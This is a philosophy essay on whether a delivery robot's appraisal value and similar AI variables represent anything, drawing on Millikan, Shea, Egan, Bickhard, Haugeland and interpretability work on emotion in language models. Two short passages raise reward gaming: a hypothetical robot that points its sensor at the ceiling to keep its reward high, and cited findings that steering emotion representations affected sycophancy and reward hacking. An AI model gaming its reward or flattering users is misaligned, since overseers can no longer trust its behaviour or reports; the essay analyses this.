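Suppose the robot finds a corridor blocked on a tenth of its trips, every blockage produces −6, and 95% of −6 values come from real blockages. A value of −6 then carries log₂(0.95 / 0.1), or about 3.2 bits, of information in favour of a blockage. The same formula measures the information a signal carries about what its receiver will do. If the robot takes a detour after −6 and at no other time, it does so on about 10.5% of trips, and −6 also carries about 3.2 bits in favour of a detour.

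Unlike Dretske's, this measure doesn't require certainty, but it still faces the disjunction problem. The signal also carries information about smears, so we need a reason to treat −6 as about blockages in particular. A natural reason is that the detour helps only when there is a blockage.

Peter Godfrey-Smith has applied sender-receiver models to communication inside a single organism. In the robot, the formula would be the sender and the route planner the receiver. The same programmer usually writes both, so the signaling code between them doesn't have to develop through trial and error.

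### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, bases content on *task functions*. A task function must be a robust outcome, one that the system can reach from different starting points and despite disturbances. Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to an organism's survival must also have stabilised the outcome, or somebody must have designed the system to produce it.

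Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line to a point T. One register, r, tracks the machine's position and another, t, stores the position of T. The machine subtracts one from the other:

δ = t − r

The result, δ, sets the speed of the wheels, and the machine stops when δ reaches zero. If somebody pushes the machine away from T, it comes back. The correlation between δ and the distance to T explains how the machine reaches T, so δ represents that distance. If noise corrupts r, the machine stops in the wrong place because it has misrepresented where it is. In a rifle, by contrast, the trigger moves the firing pin and the pin sets off the round, which fully explains the firing without appeal to representation.

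The definition mentions design, but Shea denies that design can explain where *underived* content comes from, because a designer's intentions are already mental states. He also distinguishes building a system to do something from intending a state to mean something, as when a programmer decides what a database entry stands for. Calling a variable "desirability" can at most give it a meaning by intention, while connecting it to a route planner makes it part of how the robot gets parcels to the ward.

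A machine that learns can acquire functions that don't come from a designer. In a variation on the example, the machine's target setting changes at random until the machine reaches a power source, and recharging then fixes the setting. Reaching that place has become a task function through learning. Shea also says recharging helps keep the machine going, but this fits awkwardly with his definition, which counts contributions to survival only in organisms.

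### One number in three robots

Suppose three delivery robots each compute an appraisal value of −6 in the same blocked corridor. The display robot uses the number only to change the face on its screen. The detour robot uses it only to trigger a search for another route. The learning robot uses it only to adjust which corridors it chooses in future.

The content of the display robot's number depends on what the face is for. If the hospital wants nurses to see the worried face and clear the way, the face does its job only when something is holding up the parcel. The number then represents a hold-up, but as part of a signal from the robot to the nurses. If the hospital just wants the robot to look endearing, the face works equally well when the lens is smeared. Its success doesn't depend on the state of the corridor, so −6 represents nothing about the corridor, apart from whatever the programmer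 intended it to mean. The same is true of many game characters whose emotions only change their expressions.

In the detour robot, −6 represents something relevant to the robot's own route. Turning back helps only if the usual route has become worse, which favours the chance reading over the estimate reading. When a smeared lens lowers the robot's estimate but the route is no worse, the detour wastes time. The harm reading isn't needed, because the detour gets the parcel to the ward whether or not a late parcel would be bad for the robot.

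The planner checks only whether the value is below −5, so −6 and −9 lead to the same search. For this planner, both mean roughly that the usual route is no longer good enough. If the programmer made it search longer for lower values, the difference between −6 and −9 could become part of the variable's content.

The learning robot treats the number as a reward for choosing the corridor, and uses it to update the corridor's score:

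new score = old score + 0.5 × (reward − old score)

A score of 0 falls to −3 after one blockage and to −4.5 after another. A trip with a reward of 0 then raises it to −2.25. The size of the reward clearly matters here, since a first reward of −12 would have lowered the score to −6. The update improves the robot's choices only if today's blockage helps predict what will happen on later trips. So the reward of −6 now represents something more general, roughly that going this way tends to set a delivery back by that much.

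Human feelings may not work like the learning robot's reward. In *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr (2026) studied people's feelings during classical conditioning, in which they learn that one stimulus predicts another, and found initial evidence that how good or bad people felt corresponded to the value of the stimulus rather than to its reinforcing effects. Parr concludes that such feelings represent value and guide behaviour alongside external rewards. An appraisal variable that informs choices while another signal provides the reward would be more like these feelings than the learning robot's −6 is.

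### When readers need different things

One robot could have the face, the planner and the learning process. Suppose a film crew blocks a corridor for one morning. The robot should take another route, so a value of −6 is correct for the planner. But the corridor is usually clear, so the same value gives the learning process wrong information about later trips.

We could say the number has a different content for each reader. Millikan allows one state to have two contents, although in the hen's call both concern the same chicks. This is a reasonable way to describe the film crew case, but then "is −6 correct?" has no answer until somebody specifies a reader.

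Another option is to count as content only the condition that every process reading the variable depends on. The planner, the learning process and a face that summons nurses all depend on something having set back the present delivery. This gives −6 a single content, but that content could become very general as programmers connected more processes. Adding a purely decorative face would leave −6 with no content, because such a face doesn't depend on anything being true about the delivery.

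Perhaps priority should go to the process that explains why the variable is in the program. If engineers wrote a desirability variable for the planner and later connected a face to it, the planner determines the variable's content and the face just displays it. This wouldn't settle every case. Marsella and Gratch, for instance, wanted EMA's appraisals both to guide coping and to make its behaviour realistic.

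Animals can have conflicting functions too. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres. Learning gives this behaviour a task function, although the behaviour is an evolutionary disadvantage. He accepts that such cases can support genuine content, but thinks representation would probably explain little if they were the only cases in nature. A robot with badly matched readers might likewise have states whose content explained less of its behaviour.

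### Interfering with the number

To find out what a reader depends on, engineers can set the variable themselves while leaving the corridor, the sensor and the rest of the program alone. They could hold it at 0 or force it to −6. The predicted failures depend on the reader:

| What reads the variable | Held at 0 when the corridor is blocked | Forced to −6 when the corridor is clear |
|---|---|---|
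| A face that summons nurses | Nobody comes to clear the way | Nurses come for nothing |
| The route planner | The robot waits and the parcel is late | The robot takes a needless detour |
| The learning process | The robot keeps choosing a bad corridor | The robot starts to avoid a good corridor |

Holding the variable at 0 should do no harm in a clear corridor, and forcing it to −6 should do none in a blocked one. So the variable is expected to do harm only when it doesn't match the corridor. This distinguishes it from the many parts of a robot that are necessary for its success but don't represent anything. Disconnecting the battery, for example, would make the parcel late in every corridor.

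In a reply to critics, Shea uses the effects of brain lesions and priming as evidence for internal representations, though he attributes those effects to the states' physical properties, not their content. Holding the robot's variable at 0 is rather like a lesion, while forcing it to −6 is more like inducing an illusion.

The same method can separate possible contents that normally occur together. Engineers could put a box in a wide corridor, where the robot can easily get past it, and force the variable to −6. If the robot then takes a detour and delivers the parcel late, the planner needs a variable that tracks more than the presence of an obstacle. Engineers could also test a rough floor that wears out the robot's wheels but doesn't slow it down. If parcels arrive on time with the variable held at 0, the planner can do its job without a variable that tracks damage to the robot.

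That conclusion assumes the planner's job is to get parcels delivered. Someone who thought its job was to protect the wheels would call the same run a failure. The experiment shows the consequences of a false value, but we need a theory of function to determine which consequences count as failures. Millikan bases function on what the planner and its predecessors did that explains why they were copied, while Shea bases it on robust outcomes with a suitable history or design.

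Testing the learning robot would take more care, because false alarms spread evenly over all its corridors might lower every score by about the same amount and leave its choices unchanged. The engineers would have to concentrate the false alarms in one corridor and see whether the robot began to avoid it.

### An agent that can give up

*A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (Marinier, Laird and Lewis, 2009) describes an agent in which several processes read appraisals. The agent is built in Soar, a general agent framework that supplies memories and a way of choosing between actions. The agent has 11 of the 16 appraisals in Scherer's theory. *Conduciveness*, the one closest to desirability, runs from −1 to 1. It is high when a direction is open and leads towards the agent's goal, and low when the direction is blocked or leads away.

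The agent moves through grid mazes and sees only the squares next to it. Before the agent attends to a direction, the program rates how sudden, unpredictable, pleasant and relevant to the goal that direction is. More extreme ratings make the agent more likely to attend to that direction. A wall on the way to the goal therefore attracts attention, even though the agent can't go through it.

A different process reads conduciveness. The program keeps a mood, which moves 10% of the way towards the current appraisals at each step. It combines the mood with those appraisals and calls the result a feeling. If the feeling's conduciveness is negative while the agent is trying to get round an obstacle, the agent may give up, and it is more likely to do so when the feeling is more intense.

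Marinier and colleagues ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. In the first four, the goal was 44 moves away. The first had a clear path, the second had walls along the path, the third required one detour, and the fourth required four detours. In the fifth, the agent couldn't reach the goal.

The agent generally took longer in harder mazes. The option to give up didn't arise in the two mazes without detours. In the next two mazes, the agent sometimes gave up even though it could have reached the goal. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the impossible maze, where the agent gave up slightly sooner than on its failed runs in the maze with four detours.

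On a consumer-based theory, the give-up process is a good source of content for conduciveness. Giving up saves effort only when the agent isn't making progress, so a strongly negative feeling represents a lack of progress. But giving up in a solvable maze doesn't prove that the feeling was wrong, because the agent chooses at random between weighted options. It might correctly register a temporary setback and still give up.

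Marinier and colleagues also labelled the agent's feelings with words such as "joy" and "anxiety", but used these labels only to analyse the results. No process in the agent reads the labels, so on a consumer-based theory they represent nothing for the agent, however well they describe its feelings.

The experiment compared different mazes, not agents with and without working appraisals. Marinier and colleagues acknowledge that a program without emotions could give up on hopeless tasks. Under the rules they describe, holding conduciveness at 0 should prevent the agent from giving up. This would help in the two solvable mazes with detours, but in the impossible maze the agent would wander until somebody stopped it. Holding conduciveness at −1 should make the agent abandon solvable mazes more often, but only those with detours.

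The agents in the five mazes didn't learn. *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (Marinier, 2008) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, with emotion as an internal source of motivation. A learning process then also reads the appraisals, as in the learning robot.

### How much goes into the content

Critics of consumer-based theories can ask why −6 doesn't represent every condition the detour needs to succeed, including that another route is open, the battery is charged, the lifts are working and the ward still needs the parcel. The same question arises for a frog, because snapping at a fly feeds it only if the fly isn't poisonous and nothing eats the frog first.

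The usual answer is to look for what varies with the variable's value. The condition of the usual route distinguishes 0 from −6, but the battery's charge doesn't, because the battery has to be charged in both cases. In "Biosemantics", Millikan requires differences between representations to correspond to differences in what they represent, which excludes many background conditions.

The open alternative route matters after −6 but not after 0, and it isn't clearly excluded from the variable's content. If we include it, −6 means that there is a better way to go. When every route is blocked, −6 is then false, because there is no better way. It would be true if it meant only that the chance of arrival had fallen.

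The robot's behaviour also has a chain of effects that ends with the manufacturer's contract. Shea deals with such chains by asking which outcome directly stabilised the behaviour. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. For the robot, the corresponding outcome is presumably the parcel's arrival. Some vagueness remains, as it does with animals. It is unclear whether the frog's signal means "food" or "fly", but few people conclude from this that frogs represent nothing.

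### The programmer chose the readers too

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the person who named the variable also wrote the planner. On this view, the planner's job is just what the programmer intended it to do, so the content of −6 still comes from the programmer.

But a programmer can choose which process reads the variable without choosing what the variable represents. Suppose a programmer writes a comment in the code saying that −6 means the robot is suffering, then connects the number to a route planner. The planner would still succeed only when the usual route had become worse, and the programmer could learn from an intervention test that the comment was wrong. The planner's job still comes from somebody's purpose, which Millikan accepts as a source of underived content and Shea doesn't.

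The sceptic's objection is weaker against a robot that learns from feedback. Suppose the robot learns that the service lift is quicker on Mondays, which its programmer didn't know. Its past success then explains why it now takes that lift. The programmer wrote the learning rule and chose the reward, but on Shea's account learning can give behaviour a function even if we haven't explained why the outcome is rewarding. People in experiments learn to press keys for points or money, and that learning explains why they press them, whether or not we know why they want money.

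If the reward is desirability itself, learning favours whatever keeps the number high. Normally this means choosing open corridors, but a robot that could tilt its sensor might learn to point it at the ceiling, where it would never detect a blockage, much as the rat learned to press the lever. Keeping the number high would then be a task function of the robot even if the parcels stopped arriving, and the robot could succeed at it without the number tracking the corridors. A separate reward that came only when the parcel arrived would prevent this, because the robot would then benefit from −6 only if the number helped it find a route that worked.

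## Content from role in reasoning and successful action

Consumer-based theories explain the content of −6 by what its readers need, while use-based theories consider a state's wider role in what the agent infers and does. On *conceptual-role semantics*, content depends on a state's links to perception, to other states and to action. On *success semantics*, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it causes succeed. An observer who takes Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* attributes beliefs and goals to a whole system wherever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their basic forms, none of these approaches requires a history of selection, so they could apply to a robot as soon as it is first switched on.

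### Links to other states

In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, adds that a thought's conceptual role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances, as well as those it actually has. He excludes effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as the boost that happy thoughts may give the immune system.

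The delivery robot's −6 has a few such links. The robot computes it from the value of arrival, 10, and the fall in its estimate from 0.9 to 0.3, and the −6 causes the robot to search for another route. If arrival had been worth 20, the result would have been −12. If the estimate had fallen only to 0.5, the result would have been −4, and the robot would have carried on.

The trading program has the same internal links, so those links can't make −6 about a corridor. Gilbert Harman avoids this problem by arguing, in a paper reproduced in part in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, that a concept's functional role includes relations to things outside the thinker. The robot's sensor and wheels would then be part of the role. If a technician mistakenly loaded the trading program into the robot, −6 would be about the corridor from the first morning, whereas Millikan's theory implies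 a delay.

However, it is harder to see how −6 could be wrong, because a smear on the lens also produces −6, and that response is as much a part of how the robot works as its response to real obstacles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides defenders of conceptual-role semantics into naturalists and normativists. Naturalists appeal to the inferences that thinkers are disposed to make, so they need some way to count the smear case as an error. Normativists can do this easily, because they appeal to the inferences that thinkers *ought* to make. But if only its engineers hold the robot to any norm, its content may depend on them after all.

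### What follows from blame

Suppose a nurse decides that a porter is to blame for losing a parcel. She will probably expect an apology, listen to excuses, and hesitate to give the porter the next parcel. She should also accept that she would be to blame if she had done the same. If inferences like these give "blameworthy" its content, we can check how many of them a program supports.

In an experiment, Mao and Gratch gave 27 people a story about a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, nobody knows which one, and the prisoner dies. Nineteen people blamed all ten marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets, and five blamed nobody. Like the majority, Mao and Gratch's model of responsibility assigns blame to all ten, because the nine who fired blanks were also trying to kill the prisoner.

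An agent can also use the model's rules to judge itself, as when the sergeant in the training simulation considers whether he was responsible for splitting the force. Mao and Gratch note that people are known to be biased about their own part in events, so the simulated sergeant may judge himself more impartially than a real sergeant would.

| Inference | Mao and Gratch's model |
|---|---|
| Someone who tried and failed is also to blame | Supported |
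| Someone who acted under orders is less to blame | Supported; the blame moves to whoever gave the order |
| Someone who didn't intend the harm is less to blame | Supported |
| A good reason can remove blame for an intended harm | Not supported |
| The person to blame owes an apology | Not supported |
| I should trust that person less | Not supported |
| I would be to blame if I had done the same | Supported |

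Mao and Gratch's formula doesn't account for good reasons for an action, because blame can fall only if the degree of responsibility or the utility of the outcome changes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's work to explain that mitigating information can reduce blame even when responsibility remains. For example, someone who injures an attacker in self-defence is responsible for the injury but may deserve no blame.

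Most of the links the model supports lead to a judgment of blame, and few lead from that judgment to anything else. Mao and Gratch suggest that the judgment could help a virtual human show anger or guilt, or deflect blame in a negotiation, but other software would have to produce that behavior.

Desirability in EMA has a fuller role. It depends on the agent's plans and drives its coping strategies, much as the thought "this ruins my plans" can lead a person to ask for help or give up. The delivery robot, by contrast, computes a blameworthiness value of 0.4 for the robot blocking the corridor, but no other part of its program uses the value.

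### How much of the role is needed

LePore (1998) notes that people who explain meaning through inference disagree about which inferences count toward a word's meaning. If all of them count, two people who disagree about whether vixens make good mothers mean different things by "vixen". Likewise, −6 would have different contents in two robots if one searched three alternative routes and the other four. If only some inferences count, we need a principle for choosing them. This is easy for "and", because anyone who understands it can infer "p and q" from p and q, and can infer either one from "p and q", but there is no comparable short list for "blameworthy".

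A defender of Mao and Gratch's model could say that the variable's limited role gives it a different content, roughly "this agent brought about something bad, or tried to, and meant to do so to this extent". That content can be false, for instance if the program misidentifies who gave the order. A critic could reply that blame with no effect on how anyone treats anyone isn't blame at all, just as a promise that binds nobody isn't a promise. This objection seems a good reason to rename the variable, but not to conclude that it represents nothing.

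If a variable gets its content from its role in reasoning, there must be some minimum role it needs to have any. The desirability of −7 that a FAtiMA author assigns to an insult has few links to other states, and the agent can't infer from it what the insult threatens or what might put things right. This role gives little more support for reading the value as "something bad happened" than as "something of type 7 happened".

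### Actions that succeed

Success semantics goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so the chicken can be said to believe that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte later developed this into a general theory that, like Papineau's, ties a belief's truth to the success of the actions based on it, whatever desire motivates them.

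The phrase "whatever desire" matters in the robot's case. A belief that the corridor is blocked could lead the robot to turn back if it wants to deliver a parcel, or to wait behind the obstacle if it wants to avoid people. Both actions depend on the corridor being blocked. The stored estimate of 0.3 could also combine with different goals, but the appraisal of −6 can't, because it already includes the value of arrival. The theory therefore applies more naturally to the estimate than to the appraisal computed from it.

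If we apply it to −6 anyway, the result depends on the robot's goal. Suppose a smear on the lens causes a detour and the parcel still arrives. If the goal is only to deliver the parcel, the action succeeded, so −6 seems to be true even though nothing was in the way. If the goal is to deliver it as soon as possible, the action failed and −6 is false. The success of a single trip also can't determine whether the estimate was correct, because a 0.3 chance of arriving can be accurate whether or not the robot arrives.

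The theory also needs an account of what the robot's goals represent. It explains the content of beliefs through the content of desires, and *Success Semantics*, a thesis defending the theory, discusses the charge that this is circular. Whyte tried to identify the content of some basic desires independently. Roughly, such a desire is for whatever normally makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that led there. The learning robot might have such a desire, if arrival both clears its goal and reinforces its choice of corridor. The hand-coded robot clears its goal on arrival, but arriving reinforces nothing. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that more recent revisions of success semantics leave problems unsolved.

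### Predicting the robot

A nurse who sees the robot stop and turn around might think that it wants to reach the ward and believes the corridor is blocked. She can then predict that it will try the east corridor. If she finds the first corridor empty, she can keep her prediction by deciding that the robot is mistaken. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and it lets her describe an error without knowing anything about the code.

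*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* groups Dennett with Donald Davidson and David Lewis as interpretivists, who hold that the right content is whatever makes best sense of a system's actions. The paper distinguishes interpretivism from conceptual-role approaches, which start from links between internal states. The nurse's interpretation makes sense of the robot without giving any content to −6 in particular. An engineer who knows the formula could also interpret −6, but would base that interpretation on what −6 contributes to the robot's behaviour.

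The intentional stance works less well for the insulted FAtiMA character. A player who assumed that he hates being insulted would correctly predict his bad mood, but would soon make false predictions, such as that he will avoid whoever insulted him. He will do that only if an author has written a rule for it.

### The job description challenge

Another Ramsey, the philosopher William Ramsey, asked in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) what we gain by calling such states representations. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we can almost always treat a system as representational but never have to. His *job description challenge* is to show how a state serves as a representation in a way that explains something its causal role alone doesn't.

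Whether a state represents anything is a different question from which content it has. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, illustrates this with William Ramsey's example of the immune system, which reliably responds to infections but doesn't seem to have the job of representing them. He calls states that merely respond to some condition "relay switches". Ward adds that other states merely trigger behaviour. A motor neuron's firing makes a muscle contract, but it doesn't represent a command to contract.

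The −7 for an insult seems to act as a causal link, since the insult produces the number and the number lowers the character's mood. Once we know this, saying that the number represents the insult as bad doesn't help explain anything the character does.

EMA's causal record has a better claim to represent something. William Ramsey is more sympathetic to representations that work as models, and *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* gives a map as an example. EMA's record works like a map because the agent uses it in place of the situation to work out what an action would lead to before taking it. If the record wrongly lists a door as unlocked, the agent will make many different plans that go through that door, and they will all fail there. Treating the record as a false description of the door explains what these failures have in common, which separate causal accounts of each run could miss.

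It is less clear that desirability in EMA also passes. The utility that a programmer attached to being injured may not correspond to anything, whereas the door entry has a real door to match. Desirability could be compared to a distance that someone works out from a map, which is wrong if the map is wrong, but that calculation also has a real distance to match.

Some philosophers think William Ramsey's standard for representation is too strict. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that simple receptors do represent things, but only in systems that we construe as organisms. This would explain why people more readily attribute representations to a frog than to a smoke alarm. It would also mean that whether the robot has representations depends on how much like an organism we take it to be.

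Success semantics faces its own version of the challenge. If a true belief is by definition one that leads to success, then saying the robot succeeded because its belief was true seems to explain nothing. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* attributes this objection to Peter Godfrey-Smith and replies that attributions of content explain success only if content and success are linked in this way. In the robot's case, saying that it arrived because it was right about the corridor does tell us that its arrival depended on the state of the corridor and wasn't luck.

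### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that talk of content is useful but denies that it describes an extra ingredient in the mind. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* calls such talk a *gloss*, an informal description that serves some purpose. In Egan's view, a complete computational theory is enough to explain why a system succeeds. Such a theory specifies the function the system computes, the steps and physical states involved, and what those states normally correlate with in the system's surroundings.

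For the delivery robot, the function is 10 × (new estimate − old estimate). The robot's states represent numbers in the limited sense that mapping them onto numbers captures how they cause one another. Egan calls this *mathematical content*, and the trading program has it too. The theory would also include the fact that in this hospital the estimate usually falls when something blocks the corridor. Engineers can then interpret −6 as "the way is blocked" and sort the robot's runs into accurate ones and mistakes, but this interpretation adds nothing to the causal explanation.

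Egan thinks even a frog's state can mean "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether a theorist wants to explain how the frog fits into its environment, how it survives or how its prey-catching works. The reading of −6 could also depend on what someone wants to explain. A programmer checking the subtraction would choose the estimate reading, and a manager asking why parcels are late would choose the chance reading.

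If Egan is right, the sceptic is correct that −6 has content only relative to somebody's purposes. But this wouldn't distinguish the robot from the nurse, because Egan's claim is about mental and neural states in general.

A commenter on Egan's post objects that picking out a "prey-catching mechanism" already involves interpretation, so she can't keep the gloss out of the theory. Egan replies that theorists use content to describe what they want to explain, but their explanation needn't use it. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that uncertainty about exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, because the mechanism and its surroundings still rule out most candidates. Orlandi compares this to an aneroid barometer, which can be an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on the system it belongs to.

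Orlandi also suggests that a realist can say mapping a system's states onto a computation predicts its behaviour so well because the states really do have content. That argument is weak for the robot, since we already know that the mapping works because engineers built the processor to do arithmetic. The argument from surroundings is better, because the robot's sensor and wheels fit the corridor reading but not the trading reading.

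### Appraisals inside language models

Training might produce something like a desirability variable in a large language model, even though nobody writes one in. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how ten fairly small models infer emotions from text, and looked for appraisal concepts in one of them, Llama 3.2 1B. Jonathan Gratch, who helped create EMA, was one of the researchers.

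Tak and colleagues used 6,800 short descriptions of real events. The writers had named the emotion they felt and rated the event on scales such as pleasantness and *other-agency*, which is how far someone else caused the event. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife", for example, named fear and gave the event the lowest score for pleasantness and the highest for other-agency. The models had to choose the writer's emotion from 13 options. They were right about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. Tak and colleagues then studied only the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly, so their results may not hold for the rest.

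A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, x. For each appraisal, the researchers fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the human rating from these numbers:

predicted rating = v · x + b

Here v is a list of weights, which we can think of as a direction inside the model, and b is a constant. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, and the probes stopped improving at about layer 10. Copying the model's internal state from one description to another around that layer usually transferred the emotion as well.

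An accurate probe isn't enough to establish a role. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it shows that the information is present, but not that changing it would change the output. Tak and colleagues tested this by adding an appraisal's direction to the model's state:

x ← x + β × z / ‖z‖

Here z is the part of v that the other appraisals' directions don't share, and β sets the strength of the change. At layer 9, adding other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it produced more "guilt". Adding pleasantness increased "joy" and "pride". When the researchers added pleasantness and subtracted other-agency together, "pride" increased and "joy" disappeared, as appraisal theory predicts for a pleasant event that nobody else caused.

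These shifts grew with β, but adding pleasantness in early layers could reduce joy and pride, and changes in late layers had little effect. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) tests a related method that steers emotions directly instead of through appraisals. The average shift was about 50% in Hindi, the weakest language, and over 80% for German theatre texts.

The experiments by Tak and colleagues are good evidence that these directions have something like a conceptual role. The directions carry information from many differently worded stories, combine with one another and affect the model's answer in sensible ways. Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals might only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions might influence appraisals rather than the reverse.

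The names also have better support than a programmer's label, because each probe had to predict ratings that people gave to descriptions it hadn't seen. But those ratings concern the person who wrote the description, so the pleasantness direction, if it represents anything, probably represents how pleasant an event was for the writer, not for the model. The delivery robot's −6 is far cruder, but it concerns the robot's own delivery.

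Other experiments bear more directly on the model's own behavior. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites work in which changing emotion representations affected sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that such causal effects don't establish an emotion that belongs to the agent. A model trained on human writing learns how people's fear, anger and shame relate to one another, and could use those relations only to predict text. An internal structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances would be better evidence.

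Researchers could look for this in a model that writes software. They could give it a task on which its attempts keep failing, with error messages that contain no emotional language, and measure whether activation along some direction changes as the model's chance of finishing falls. They could then hold that activation constant and see whether the model persists with an approach it would otherwise have abandoned.

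## Whether anything is good or bad for the agent itself

People use "bad for" in two senses. Rust is bad for a car because it stops the car from working properly. Grief is bad for a person in a further sense, which gives other people a reason to comfort them for their own sake. A desirability value could represent a setback in the first sense even if nothing was ever bad for the agent in the second. Similarly, a language model could have an activation direction that tracked its own failures even if failing didn't matter to it.

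Critics who deny that the delivery robot's −6 means anything *for the robot* may require that the robot be able to discover its own mistakes, that it have needs of its own, or that the whole robot, rather than one component, make the evaluation.

### Discovering a mistake

In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that a state represents something for a system only if the system could detect that the state was wrong, which he calls *system-detectable error*. A biologist who knows how frogs evolved can call a frog's snap at a pebble a mistake, but the frog knows nothing about its ancestors. Bickhard concludes that theories based on history explain error only for an observer.

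In Mark Bickhard's theory, interactivism, representation begins with expectations about the results of one's own actions. When a frog detects a fly, its nervous system indicates that snapping is possible and would lead to a certain internal state, such as the one that follows eating. On this view, the frog represents an opportunity to eat rather than the fly itself. It can check whether it has reached the expected state without representing anything outside itself. If it snaps and doesn't reach that state, the indication was false, and the frog can use that failure to guide what it does next.

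The delivery robot has no such expectation. It turns away after computing −6, and nothing that happens later tests that appraisal. Engineers could change this by making the robot roll slowly towards any reported obstacle and expect its bumper switch to close within three seconds. If the switch stayed open, the expectation would have failed.

That still wouldn't show that −6 was mistaken, because a real obstacle might have driven away. The robot could check by turning around. If the cause was a smear on the lens, the sensor would report an obstacle in the same part of its view whichever way the robot faced. The robot could then mark the original report as false, restore its estimate to 0.9, recalculate the desirability as 10 × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0, and compare this with the −6 in its log. The difference would show that −6 was an error on the chance reading, but on the estimate reading −6 was correct.

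An error in the 0.3 estimate is harder to detect, because a single trip can't reveal it. If 0.3 is right, the robot should arrive about six times in 20 trips down corridors with that estimate, so 18 arrivals would suggest that the estimate was too low. But a robot that always takes a detour when desirability falls below −5 never makes those trips, so it would sometimes have to ignore its appraisals to find out whether they were right.

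A defender of Millikan could reply that Bickhard confuses what makes a state false with how an animal finds out. A frog that spits out a pebble has noticed that something went wrong, but evolutionary history could still be what made the snap a mistake. This reply seems right, but Bickhard's requirement is still useful because an agent that can't detect its failures can't learn from them. The requirement is also fairly modest, since Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, asks only that a system sometimes be able to detect its errors, however fallibly.

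A machine could meet this requirement with a few more lines of code, and Bickhard accepts that machines can have representations. But the bumper test checks only the robot's beliefs about the corridor. Nothing the robot could encounter would contradict the value of 10 that the programmer assigned to arrival.

### Having something to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". One of his examples is a story in which a dog frightens a woman's pet rat, the rat runs up the leg of her jeans, and she has to take them down in public to get it out. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the story is funny because it is embarrassing, and that only someone with a sense of self can be embarrassed.

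In Haugeland's view, guilt and shame also require a sense of self. A program could use Mao and Gratch's rules to give its own action a high blameworthiness value, but it might have no view of itself that this value could damage.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland connects caring with original content. He thinks a state can be wrong about something only because people are committed to getting things right. His example is science, where a theory rules out certain results but an experiment may produce one anyway. A person who didn't care about the conflict couldn't be a scientist, and sometimes a scientist has to give up the whole theory.

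The robot with the bumper test also detects a conflict and resolves it, but only because its program makes it do so. Haugeland says a person can refuse to follow a rule after deciding it is wrong, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program.

Requiring an agent to take responsibility is too strict as a general test of representation, since frogs would fail it too. Haugeland presents it as a condition for a kind of original content that, as far as we know, only humans have.

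Enactivists, who trace the mind to the way living things maintain themselves, propose a condition that a frog can meet. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask how features of the world could matter to a robot itself and not only to its designer. They quote Ezequiel Di Paolo's view that "something fundamental is still missing" from today's robots.

Froese and Ziemke argue that, besides sensors and motors, the system needs *constitutive autonomy*, which roughly means that it continually produces and maintains itself, and *adaptivity*, which means that it adjusts what it does when its survival is at risk. A bacterium has both, and sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food. The delivery robot doesn't make its own parts, and it could be switched off for a year without much harm.

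Bickhard draws a similar contrast using physics. An atom stays stable if nothing disturbs it, but a candle flame lasts only while it exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. The flame helps to sustain itself by melting wax and drawing in fresh air, but it can't do anything else if the wax runs out. A bacterium can change what it does. It keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar, and tumbles when it is heading towards less.

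For Bickhard, a process serves a function when it helps a system of this kind persist, whatever the system's history. If a lion came into existence by chance, its heart would serve a function immediately. This avoids the usual Swampman objection, but it doesn't help the robot in the cupboard.

It is less clear that self-maintenance makes anything good or bad for a system. *Living systems* argues that the dynamic relationship between an organism and its environment doesn't justify the way enactivists talk about purposes. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting wax, but few people think it is bad for the flame to go out. A bacterium has more ways to maintain itself, but that alone doesn't explain why its existence is worth maintaining. Enactivists have found a real difference between organisms and ordinary robots, but they still have to show that this difference makes things good or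 bad for organisms.

### A robot that monitors itself

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They propose machines that regulate their own condition, as animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar, a process called homeostasis. They suggest that homeostasis could give machines a source of motivation and a way of evaluating their behaviour that is akin to feeling, and that under certain conditions such machines might care about what they do.

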